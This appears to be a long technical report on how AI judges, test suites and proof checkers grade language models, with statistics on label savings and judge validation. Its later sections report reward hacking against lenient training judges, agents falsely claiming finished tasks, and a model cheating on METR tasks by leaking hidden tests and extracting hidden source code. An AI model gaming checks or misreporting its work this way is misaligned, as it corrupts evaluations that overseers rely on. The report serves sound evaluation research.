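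Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that an AI judge should only advise, and that a rejection by a mechanical check should always override the judge's approval. Wahi's evidence comes from systems that automatically rewrite their own instructions to raise a score, where a lenient judge does the most damage. An evaluator who only wants to measure a model has less reason to adopt the rule, because it makes every false rejection by the tests final. On SWE-bench, an expert or a good judge has the most to correct among the rejected patches.

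### A proof in Lean

A proof checker comes closer to settling correctness than a test suite does. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check step by step. Suppose the task is to prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². Grading a Lean proof takes four steps:

1. Someone translates the question into a formal statement, which covers every natural number *n*.
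2. The evaluated model writes a proof of that statement in Lean.
3. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the previous ones. The evaluator also confirms that the proof adds no assumptions of its own and doesn't use "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step.
4. Someone compares the formal statement with the original question.

The third step almost never accepts an invalid proof. The checker can't do the fourth step, and formal statements can contain errors that are easy to overlook. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. A formula that looks like the one in the question can therefore mean something else. If the formal assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion can be proved from them, and Lean accepts the proof. In each case the proof is valid but doesn't answer the question, so grading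 by the kernel alone gives a false acceptance.

Formal checking also produces false rejections. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of formally verified programs, counts a submission as correct only if the checker certifies it for all possible inputs, whereas ordinary tests cover a finite set. A correct program fails if the model leaves out part of the proof, such as a loop invariant (a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats). The score therefore measures skill at writing formal proofs as well as programming. The benchmark also ends with a separate check of meaning to catch cheating and programs that don't implement the intended algorithm, since the formal checker evidently doesn't always rule these out.

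When the benchmark supplies the formal statements, an expert compares each one with its question once. If the model writes its own statement instead, someone has to compare the two for every answer, which is still much less work than reading a long proof unless the statement relies on pages of new definitions.

Research mathematics often falls into this second category. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the results without them could contain errors. Independent mathematicians have had almost no time to check the collection. To check a formalized result, they need to read the statement and its definitions, whereas for the others they have to follow the whole argument.

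When Lean has already settled some results, an evaluator estimating what share are correct can save expert labels by using them only on the rest. Suppose half of the results in a collection have Lean proofs of the right statement and 80% of the others are correct, for a true score of 90%. If experts label results at random, half of their labels go to results that Lean has already settled, and the label-saving factor is only 1.1. If they label only the results without Lean proofs and the evaluator weights the two halves equally, the factor is 2.25. This can exceed two because the two-fold limit holds only for randomly drawn labels.

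The Lean proofs are little evidence about the unformalized results, though. Whoever wrote the formal proofs may have started with the results easiest to formalize, and some results may lack a formal proof because an attempt at one failed.

### A factual claim checked by search

No program can settle most factual claims, so here the judge has to weigh the evidence. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a fact checker on a 2024 method called SAFE. Suppose that an answer includes the sentences "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. It had the longest suspension span in the world until 1964." The checker handles them as follows:

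1. A language model splits the text into separate claims, here the opening date and the record.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, which means replacing "It" with "The Golden Gate Bridge".
3. It searches the web for each claim and decides whether the results support it.
4. A final call to a model weighs all the findings and gives the verdict.

The judge doesn't need to know anything about bridges, but it has to split the text and read the search results correctly. The tool doesn't check whether the pages it finds are reliable. Errors also add up over a long answer. A checker that wrongly disputes 2% of true claims will find fault with about a third of fully correct answers that contain 20 claims.

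Findeis and colleagues tested the fact checker on pairs of long factual responses, after inserting errors into one of each pair. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the accurate response 63% of the time without search and 81% with it. With a more detailed prompt, which also told the judge to write its own response for comparison, it scored 78% without search and 80% with it. The detailed prompt alone gave most of the gain that search gave. Non-experts picked the accurate response about 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie.

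### The same answers with and without tools

Findeis and colleagues also let judges run code. Two other studies compare judges with and without code execution on the same answers. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the judge chose between a right and a wrong answer to questions in maths, science, programming and instruction-following. In *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), the judge had no access to the official tests or a reference solution, and accepted or rejected 900 programs for the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). Five language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and five human competitors wrote the programs.

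The table gives the share of correct verdicts. Guessing would score 50% on the pairs. In the contest set, two thirds of the programs are wrong, so judging every program wrong would score 66.7%. The label-saving factors are calculated from each row's best figure, assuming unlimited verdicts and equal numbers of false acceptances and false rejections.

| Study | Judge | Graded | No tools | Tools | Tools and training | Factor |
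|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findeis and colleagues | GPT-4o, simple prompt | Long factual pairs | 63% | 81% | | 1.6 |
| Findeis and colleagues | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | Long factual pairs | 78% | 80% | | 1.6 |
| Findeis and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Hard programming pairs | 31% | 71% | | 1.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mixed pairs | 74.8% | 78.0% | | 1.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mixed pairs | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% | 1.4 |
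| Deng and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Contest programs | 70.6% | 83.2% | | 1.6 |
| Deng and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | Contest programs | 65.1% | 71.4% | 87.4% | 2.1 |

Tools helped in every row, but often only slightly, and only the last judge got past the two-fold limit. With 35 billion parameters, it is small compared with the frontier models whose programs it graded, so its result is the best evidence that tools can get a weaker judge past that limit. Without tools, it did worse than a judge that rejects everything.

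The largest gain, on hard programming pairs, is partly due to how the test was built. The correct programs came from the original dataset and the wrong ones from GPT-4, and judges that couldn't run the code preferred GPT-4's style. A judge that is wrong 69% of the time is almost as informative as one that is right 71%, since the evaluator can reverse its verdicts.

Tools made some judges worse. On simple programming tasks, where judges without tools were right more than 97% of the time, code execution lowered accuracy by up to nine points. On hard versions of grade-school maths problems, a judge with the detailed prompt and no tools beat every judge that used tools. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by tool-using judges on general tasks. The judge had picked the wrong tool in nine of them, and in 18 it was wrong with or without tools.

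Training a judge to use a tool often matters more than giving it access to one. One test in Xu and colleagues' set asks for a letter in capitals that uses the letter O at least 40 times, which a few lines of code can check. The untrained Qwen3-8B counted without code and got 23, while the trained judge's code counted 58. When the untrained model scored answers one at a time, giving it a code interpreter lowered its accuracy on such instruction-following tests from 57% to 34%. After training with the tool, its accuracy rose to 78%.

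Deng and colleagues also saw little benefit from tools alone on hard problems. Being able to run code raised Qwen3.6-35B's accuracy on the easier contest programs from 66% to 86%. On the harder ones, accuracy stayed at about 65% and reached 84.5% after training.

On a separate set of 1,525 faulty programs, the untrained judge rejected 87% without tools but only 69% when it could run its own tests. Those tests probably missed the bugs, and the judge treated the passing results as evidence that the programs were correct. Training brought the rejection rate back to about 85%. Evaluators should still expect a judge that writes its own tests to accept some faulty programs.

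Judges may also stop using their tools. In a trial run, Deng and colleagues rewarded the judge only for correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the judge could get a high reward by rejecting almost everything. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one, and its accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%. They fixed this by giving most of the reward for a rejection only when the judge produced an input that broke the program.

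The survey by You and colleagues also found mixed results when comparing published judges on shared benchmarks. On RM-Bench, the judge that Xu and colleagues trained scored 83.7%, against 73.9% for the best judge without tools or other agent features. The four other agent-style judges scored between 50% and 67%. On JudgeBench, the best judge without these features was slightly ahead. Both benchmarks use fixed pairs of responses, many of which a judge can assess without outside evidence, so they only partly test the benefit of tools.

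### What the tools cost

In Findeis et al.'s experiments, the tool-using steps took most of the computing, and the team reused the same runs across several baselines to save money. You et al. point out that costs compound when each check depends on the previous one. Xu et al., however, report no extra cost at inference. They allowed at most three tool calls per verdict and favoured short reasoning with few calls in training.

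During one stage of training, Deng and colleagues' judge typically used about 17,000 tokens (pieces of text) over ten turns to reach a verdict. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, 1,000 verdicts would cost about $17, excluding the text that the judge rereads at each turn. That is less than an expert would charge for an hour. A penalty on length cut the typical verdict to about 13,000 tokens, but the share of faulty programs that the judge could break fell from 62.3% to 59.1%.

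Spending the money on repeated attempts instead would have achieved less. One attempt by the trained judge with tools broke more faulty programs than the best of eight attempts by the same model without either.

### Counting only the failures a judge can demonstrate

When a judge writes counterexamples, a program can decide part of the verdict. The program confirms that the problem allows the judge's input, then runs it through both the model's answer and a reference solution. If the results conflict, the answer is wrong and no expert needs to look at it. If the judge rejects an answer without producing such an input, the evaluator can ignore the rejection.

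This matters a lot for strong models. On the harder contest programs, the trained judge accepted 77% of correct programs and rejected about 89% of wrong ones. For a model that scores 90%, those rates give a label-saving factor of only 1.2, because most of the rejected programs would be correct.

If only demonstrated failures count, the judge makes no false rejections. It demonstrated failures in 79% of the wrong programs in this set, which gives a factor of about 4.5 for the same model. These figures are calculated from the published rates and may be optimistic, because the programs came from a mixture of authors and a strong model's remaining bugs are probably subtler.

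A harder set, with subtler bugs, contains 1,046 programs that had passed an online judge's standard tests before someone in the community found an input that broke them. The trained judge broke 51% of these, which lowers the factor to 1.9. That so many incorrect programs passed also shows that even well-developed contest tests produce false acceptances.

For each problem, the method needs a reference solution and a program that validates inputs. Deng and colleagues hired experienced competitive programmers to write the validators. As with reference answers, this work is done only once per problem. The method doesn't transfer easily to essays or open-ended advice, where no input would expose an error.

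### Checkers that a model writes

Some answers leave a record that a simple program can check, and most of the work is in writing the program. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), which tests voice agents on simulated phone calls, compared a hand-written checker with language-model judges. A judge given a prose description of what should happen agreed with the checker on 76 of 88 calls. When the judge instead answered explicit questions, each supplied with the evidence needed to answer it, agreement rose to 85. The checker itself sometimes misread spoken postal codes.

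In *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?* (2026), tools could measure every requirement, and judges with the same tools mostly reproduced the script's verdicts. If a task can be broken down into measurable requirements like these, a script costs less than an AI judge.

Zhang and colleagues had a language model write the checking program for each task before it saw any answers. One design rule is that changes in the environment count for more than what the agent wrote, because an agent can claim to have cancelled a booking when it hasn't. They measured agreement with the benchmarks' official verdicts using Cohen's kappa, the unweighted form of the measure used earlier for olympiad proofs. GLM-5.2 wrote all the checkers, but the software around it varied.

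On customer-service tasks, their system reached a kappa of 0.79, while seven general-purpose coding agents reached between 0.16 and 0.73. The system reached 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, and 0.47 and 0.55 on two sets of command-line tasks. Squaring kappa gives a rough lower bound on *R*, so the system's four results correspond to label-saving factors of at least 2.6, 2.1, 1.3 and 1.4. The general-purpose agents scored low on the command-line tasks partly because they often failed to deliver a working checker.

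The checkers that did run mostly erred by rejecting correct solutions, the same weakness that *Judging Is Not Enumerating* found in model-written test suites. For SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues tested the checkers on the official patch, an empty patch and the official patch with one line missing. None of these was a correct solution that looked different from the official one, so the false-rejection rate on a real model's patches could be higher.

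Evaluators should test any checker, whoever wrote it, both for rejecting correct answers and for accepting wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues accept a benchmark's official verdicts only if the checker passes the reference solution and gives the same result three times. On some benchmarks they also remove one check from the program to see whether the verdict on any sample answer changes. If none does, the sample answers don't test that check.

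*EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks in professional software, also submits alternative valid solutions to test whether its checkers are too narrow. The checkers accepted all 85, as well as 96 reference solutions after repairs. They also rejected every defective submission, but those were empty deliveries and reports without the required files, so this is weak evidence that the checkers would catch near misses.

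A crash in the checking software also needs its own category. In one of Wahi's systems, the software couldn't read a broken judge's output and silently recorded the middle rating of 3 out of 5. That rating happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the working judge's scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. If the software had recorded a missing verdict, the evaluator would have noticed that the judge no longer worked.

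## Testing the judge on the evaluated model's own answers

Published accuracy figures for a judge come from other models' answers. To learn how accurately the judge grades the evaluated model's answers, the evaluator has to label some of them. This adds little work, because the same labels also go into the debiased estimate.

### The procedure

1. Write down what counts as a correct answer, run the model on all the tasks, and draw a random sample of its answers.
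2. Have experts label the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, since an expert who knows the verdict may follow it.
3. Run the judge on every answer, including the labelled ones, and look at how many verdicts of each kind it gives.
4. On the labelled answers, estimate the share of correct answers that the judge accepts (*p*) and the share of wrong answers that it rejects (*q*), each with its own interval.
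5. Put these and the model score into the formula for the label-saving factor, and work out an interval for the factor too.
6. Decide whether to rely on the judge, keep buying labels or drop the judge.

The third step takes a minute and catches errors unrelated to judging. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a first run in which a judge apparently marked 190 trivia answers correct, none incorrect and 10 retracted, which gave a model with only 1.5 billion parameters a perfect initial score. The software that read the verdicts searched for the word "correct", which is also part of "incorrect", so it counted incorrect verdicts as correct.

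The evaluator should choose the judge and write its prompt using different labels from the ones used to test it. If you try ten prompts on the same 300 answers and keep the best, its agreement rate on those answers will be higher than you should expect on new ones, because it came out best partly through luck.

Suppose the experts label 300 answers and find 270 correct, and the counts come out like this:

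| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 262 | 8 | 270 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 24 | 30 |

The judge agrees with the labels on 95.3% of answers, about five points above the majority baseline of 90%. It accepts 97% of correct answers (95% interval 94% to 99%) and rejects 80% of wrong ones (61% to 92%). The second interval is much wider because only 30 answers were wrong. The label-saving factor is 2.3, with an interval of roughly 1.6 to 4 by a standard approximation, so 300 labels aren't enough to tell whether this judge gets past the two-fold limit.

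The next step depends on the precision the evaluator wants. To match 1,000 expert labels, a judge with a factor of 2.3 needs about 440 labels, while one with a factor of 1.6 needs about 625. The sensible choice here is to buy another 140 labels, for a total of 440, and recalculate. If even the low end of the interval gave enough precision, the evaluator could stop at 300 labels and rely on the judge. If the high end were about 1.1, the judge would save at most a tenth of the labels, and it would be reasonable to drop it unless it is already set up and costs almost nothing to run.

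The rule for when to stop labelling should depend on the width of the interval for the score, never on the score itself. An evaluator who keeps labelling until the model looks good enough will report a score that is too high.

### What 300 agreements show

If the judge agrees with the experts on all 300 answers, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%, because a judge with a true error rate of 1% would have a 5% chance of getting through 300 answers without a mistake. When there are no disagreements, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of labels.

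The same shortcut gives a much weaker result for the wrong answers. The judge rejected all 30, but its false acceptance rate could still be almost 10%, compared with about 1% for its false rejection rate on the 270 correct answers.

For a model that scores 90%, a ten-fold saving requires about 99% agreement, so even a perfect record on 300 answers is barely enough evidence for the claim. The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens. The last column assumes a model score of exactly 90%, unlimited verdicts and judge mistakes of the least favourable kind.

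| Labels | Disagreements | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) | Lowest plausible label-saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% | 3.1 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 9.1 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 5.8 |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% | 3.6 |

Three disagreements in 300 is 99% agreement. If that rate were exact, it would mean a nine- or ten-fold saving in labels, but the true saving could be less than four-fold.

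These limits are a little too high because the model score is uncertain too. If the true score were 93%, which is still consistent with 30 wrong answers in 300, the limit in the second row would fall from 9.1 to 6.6. A more cautious method starts by treating every value of *p* and *q* as equally likely, then updates on the labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* does this to set its range for the judge's error rates. With 300 perfect agreements, this method gives a lower limit of about six.

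An evaluator who wants to replace 1,000 labels with 100 can't confirm the ten-fold saving with those 100 labels. Even if the judge agrees with every label, the evaluator can establish only a three-fold saving. Establishing a ten-fold saving takes about 330 labels with no disagreements for a model that scores 90%, and about 1,500 for one that scores 98%. A claim of large savings therefore needs a large validation set or many earlier evaluations of similar models, though evidence from earlier evaluations has its own problems.

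### If the judge turns out to be poor

The evaluator can get a valid score without proving that the judge saves labels, because the debiased estimate corrects for the judge's average error on this model's answers. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* describes estimates of this kind as asymptotically valid, meaning that their intervals become reliable as the number of labels grows. With few labels and an accurate judge, the intervals can be badly wrong. For example, if a judge agrees with all 100 labels, the measured correction is zero for every answer, and the textbook formula treats that correction as known exactly.

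Suppose the wrong answers this judge accepts actually make up 2% of all answers. It then has a 13% chance of agreeing with all 100 labels, in which case the reported score would be two points too high and its interval would leave out the true score. The estimate is still unbiased, because in other samples the correction is too large.

The judge's pass rate can't differ from the true score by more than its disagreement rate. With 300 labels and no disagreements, the true score is therefore within about one point of the pass rate, apart from chance variation in the verdicts. Labels alone would give a margin of about 3.4 points. The interval based on the disagreement rate is wider than the textbook formula's but much more trustworthy.

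All this assumes that the labels are right. When the judge is accurate, many of its disagreements with the experts may be the experts' mistakes. Having the experts recheck only those answers corrects the labels only where it favours the judge, and misses the answers that both got wrong. A second expert should also relabel a random sample of the agreements.

### Why last year's validation may not apply

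Validating a judge once and using it for every later model would save a lot of labels. The correction that Lee and colleagues prefer allows this, but only if the judge accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones at the same rates as when it was validated.

An evaluator who doesn't test the judge on the new model's own answers can misestimate that model's score. Suppose last year's labels showed that a judge accepts 97% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. The new model answers 95% of tasks correctly, but its mistakes are harder to see and the judge rejects only 60% of them. The judge passes 94.2% of the answers, and correcting for last year's error rates gives an estimated score of 96.3%. The evaluator reports that the model fails on 3.7% of tasks when it really fails on 5%, and can't detect the error from the verdicts alone.

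Dietz also argues, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, that testing a judge of search systems against human assessors validates it only for systems like those in the test. Dietz therefore recommends collecting new human judgments in every evaluation cycle. The judge's error rates can change because the new model makes subtler mistakes, shares the judge's mistakes, or learned in training to satisfy judges.

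Zhou and colleagues found that judges miss more of a stronger model's mistakes. A stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, so the higher miss rate is hard to detect. A sample of 300 answers from a model that scores 98% contains about six wrong ones. If the judge rejects all six, its false acceptance rate could still be as high as 39%.

### Shared errors

A judge is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they chose among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but accurate models made similar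 mistakes even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, especially related ones, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It scored more accurate models too low. They advise calibrating every pair of model and judge against true labels.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied judges that grade free-text answers without an answer key. They first measured the similarity between the judge and the evaluated model on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Their measure works like the kappa used for olympiad proofs, but it compares the options two models choose and adjusts for their accuracies.

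Nine judges then graded 39 models on 8,707 questions. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%, so the judge ranked the two in the wrong order. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after accounting for the models' accuracy.

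This is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues note that proving the cause would require making a model less similar without making it worse. They also compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers, and found that mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose. If that continues, choosing a judge from another company will help less, although Lu and colleagues' results on puzzles and maths favoured judges from another family.

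The extreme case is a model that judges itself. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. To separate leniency from shared error, Jin and colleagues also had every model judge every other model's wrong answers without knowing who wrote them. For each of the six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

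Having the judge solve the problem again without seeing the answer didn't help much, because in 79% of cases it repeated the mistake or made a compatible one. A narrower check worked better. The judge works out what visible detail would separate the proposed answer from a rival one, then looks for that detail without knowing which answer is under test. This cut false acceptances by about 15 points compared with the best alternative that hid the answer. Even so, a judge from the same family as the evaluated model should be the last choice.

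Evaluators often have several judges vote in the hope that their errors will cancel, and some treat a panel's verdict as the ground truth. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were unrelated, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By Hossain and colleagues' formula, three judges with this correlation provide as much information as 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one judge.

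Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the amount of independent information, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar problem. Even at high reasoning effort, language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge, built for making decisions.

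Some evidence shows less overlap between judges' errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made when checking long research reports and coding work against rubrics. On average, only 16% of their errors overlapped on the reports and 21% on the code. Hossain and colleagues' figures imply an overlap of about 40% between two frontier judges, if we count shared errors as a fraction of all errors that either makes.

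Judges may make the same mistake on a misleading response but interpret a vague criterion differently, so their errors may overlap more on some tasks than on others. The amount of overlap can't be guessed from the models' names. A panel's verdict can't replace expert labels in a validation, because a panel that shares the judge's errors will confirm them.

### Models trained against a judge

Developers increasingly use AI judges to train models as well as to evaluate them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a judge or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. An answer that the judge wrongly accepts gets the same reward as a correct one, so training also makes such answers more common.

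In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested two training judges that marked which rubric criteria medical and science answers met. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 76–83% of criteria, and the strong one, gpt-oss-120B, agreed on 92%. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria newly credited by the judge the whole panel rejected.

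With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The weak judge's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. Most of the wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated or merely touched on the right topic. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gains in the second half of training.

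The panel consists of language models, so these figures could miss errors that all of the judges share. They still show that an agreement rate measured before training can greatly overstate agreement after training. A better judge also doesn't fix flaws in the rubric. Even when the strong judge was used in training, frontier models that used the rubric preferred the trained model. Without the rubric, they preferred the original and rated its answers as more accurate and concise.

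An experiment with an exact checker avoids the doubt about the panel. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained the same model against a lenient checker and against an exact one. After training against the lenient checker, the model scored 0.94 on that checker, but its true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. Training against the exact checker raised the true score to 0.87. The test set had only 96 items, but the gap between 0.94 and 0.67 is much too large to be chance.

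Such failures don't always happen. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, a judge's weakness does damage only if the model can stumble on it during training. In one experiment it covers, training collapsed in five runs out of ten. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't reliably predict whether models will exploit it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) saw models exploit a judge with 97.9% accuracy in more training runs than a judge with 93.3% accuracy.

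An evaluator who does no training may still encounter these effects, because the developer may have trained the model against the same judge or a similar one. A random sample of the model's own answers protects against this if the experts read the answers closely and the trick is common enough to appear in the sample.

Agents that carry out tasks on a computer can mislead a judge even if nobody trained them against one, because they sometimes report finishing a task when they haven't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested how well five judges, under several prompts, could detect these false reports in customer-service tasks. No judge had more than a 65% chance of rating a random real success above a random false one, even when given the full description of what the agent should have done. Guessing would give 50%.

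### How cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score

Models can also cheat their way past programs that check results. In June, METR (2026), a research organization that measures AI capabilities, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's standard set of software tasks at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

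METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
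|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval in the second row is very wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The standard rule could be too harsh, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, or too lenient, because METR can mark only the cheating it detects.

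More labels wouldn't settle this. An expert who only confirms that the tests passed will label a cheating run as a success, while one who reads the whole run and applies METR's rule will label it as a failure. The judge may agree very closely with the first expert's labels. The two sets of labels give unbiased estimates of different quantities, so the evaluator has to choose the rule before labelling, and should report the score under both rules when cheating is common.

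Planted test cases can help detect cheating. Wahi found agents that reached a 100% pass rate by reading stored answers, when their true rate was 68%. The team responded by adding test cases that no honest agent could pass, so a perfect score became evidence of cheating. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, tests its checker on altered copies of correct runs. An agent trained against an early version of the checker learned to confuse the language model that did part of the checking. Adding a check on the style of the agent's output stopped this.

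### Common failures

| Failure | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Software misreads the verdicts | Impossible counts, such as no wrong answers from a weak model | Compare some raw verdicts with the recorded ones before using any |
| Too few wrong answers in the sample | No false acceptances, but a high upper limit on their rate | Buy more labels or plan for a smaller saving |
| The new model's mistakes are subtler | The judge rejects fewer wrong answers than it did for the last model | Label a fresh sample of the new model's answers |
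| Judge and model share errors | Several judges accept an answer that experts reject | Use a less similar judge or give it a reference, and don't let a panel replace the experts |
| Training has taught the model to satisfy judges | The judge's score rises while the experts' score doesn't | Keep the evaluation judge out of training, and label answers from the final model |
| The model cheats the checker | The score changes a lot depending on how suspicious runs count | Set the rule in advance, read whole runs and plant tasks that can't be passed honestly |
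| The labels are wrong | A second expert often sides with the judge | Relabel disagreements and a random sample of agreements |

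## Which frontier evaluations meet the condition

An evaluator can usually find out which grader a benchmark uses and how high the best models score. The grader's rate of agreement with experts is harder to find, especially in a form that can be used to calculate the label savings.

Each evaluation gets one of four verdicts: a weaker judge has already shown agreement well above the majority baseline; a program decides almost everything, which leaves few expert labels to save; a weaker judge could plausibly get past the two-fold limit, but no published figure settles it; or the evidence points against that.

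The label-saving factors below come from applying the earlier formula to published figures, and they assume unlimited judge verdicts. Where a study reports only kappa, the factor is calculated from kappa squared and is therefore a minimum.

### Evaluations that a program grades

Many of the best-known benchmarks leave experts little to grade. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines nine evaluations in its Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, test suites, a grading server or an objective check of completion determine the scores on four of the nine, which carry 40% of the weight. Tests and an AI judge together grade a fifth evaluation. The scoring rules don't mention a human expert for any of the nine.

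Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, is one of the four. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for the model of that name, reports that the model scored 57.9%, the highest of six recent models. The audits of SWE-bench showed that experts need to repair such tests, but only once per test.

FrontierCode is less clear-cut, because an AI judge applies a rubric alongside the tests. A code change that fails any blocking check scores zero, so one false rejection by the judge can wipe out a model's score on a task. On the main set of version 1.1, Claude Fable 5 scored 53.5%, Claude Opus 5 53.4% and GPT-6 Astra 53.3%, so a judge that is slightly stricter with one model's style could easily reorder them. It therefore matters how often the judge agrees with experienced developers, even though tests do much of the grading.

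In cybersecurity, running an exploit shows whether it works. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where models turn known software flaws into working attacks, and 42.4% on the harder ExploitGym. It scored 39.0% on a new set of flaws from June to August 2026, and while working on that set it found and used two previously unknown flaws. A check only for whether the attack succeeded would pass such a run even if the task was about another flaw, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand whether such a success counts. Experts still led the assessments of open-ended attacks on hardened browsers and operating systems.

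The original OSWorld benchmark for computer use graded agents with scripts that inspect the machine after the agent finishes. Astra scored 72.6% on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0. This score is an average that includes partial credit, not the share of tasks completed. Grading by program doesn't settle every dispute here either. OpenAI notes that it compared Astra with Claude scores from the official settings because Anthropic had reported scores for Claude Fable 5.1 with modified tasks and grading.

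A script also checks the final answers in FrontierMath, where Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier. At that score, a judge would have to be almost perfect to save labels, but no labels are needed as long as the script's answer key is right.

Open problems have no answer key, but a program can still grade some of them. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* mentions one, which is to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1. A program can check that a proposed arrangement fits and compare its size with the best one known, although it can't confirm that no smaller one exists. Many other open problems ask for a proof. Astra helped to show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. A script can't verify a claim about infinitely many numbers by trying cases, so someone has to follow the argument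 or translate it into a language such as Lean.

### Hard-to-find facts

BrowseComp questions have short answers that take a long search to find. Astra scored 91.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8%. In August 2026, OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, ran Claude Opus 5 with a different search tool and got 89.0%, with a 95% interval of 86.2% to 91.3%. The 0.7-point gap between the two leading scores is much smaller than the width of that interval.

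An AI judge grades the answers and is given the correct one. Its prompt, reprinted in *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), instructs it to extract the final answer, compare it with the correct one and not try to solve the problem. This Chinese version of the benchmark used GPT-4o as the judge, which is much weaker than the models now tested.

A judge that only has to match answers to a key should do well. But when the model scores 91.5%, as Astra does on BrowseComp, a two-fold saving in labels requires at least 92.8% agreement, even if the judge makes only false rejections. Qwen3-8B reached 94% agreement on VerifyBench when given the answer key. The same agreement on Astra's BrowseComp answers would reduce the labels needed by a factor of only 1.6 if the judge's mistakes were split evenly between false rejections and false acceptances.

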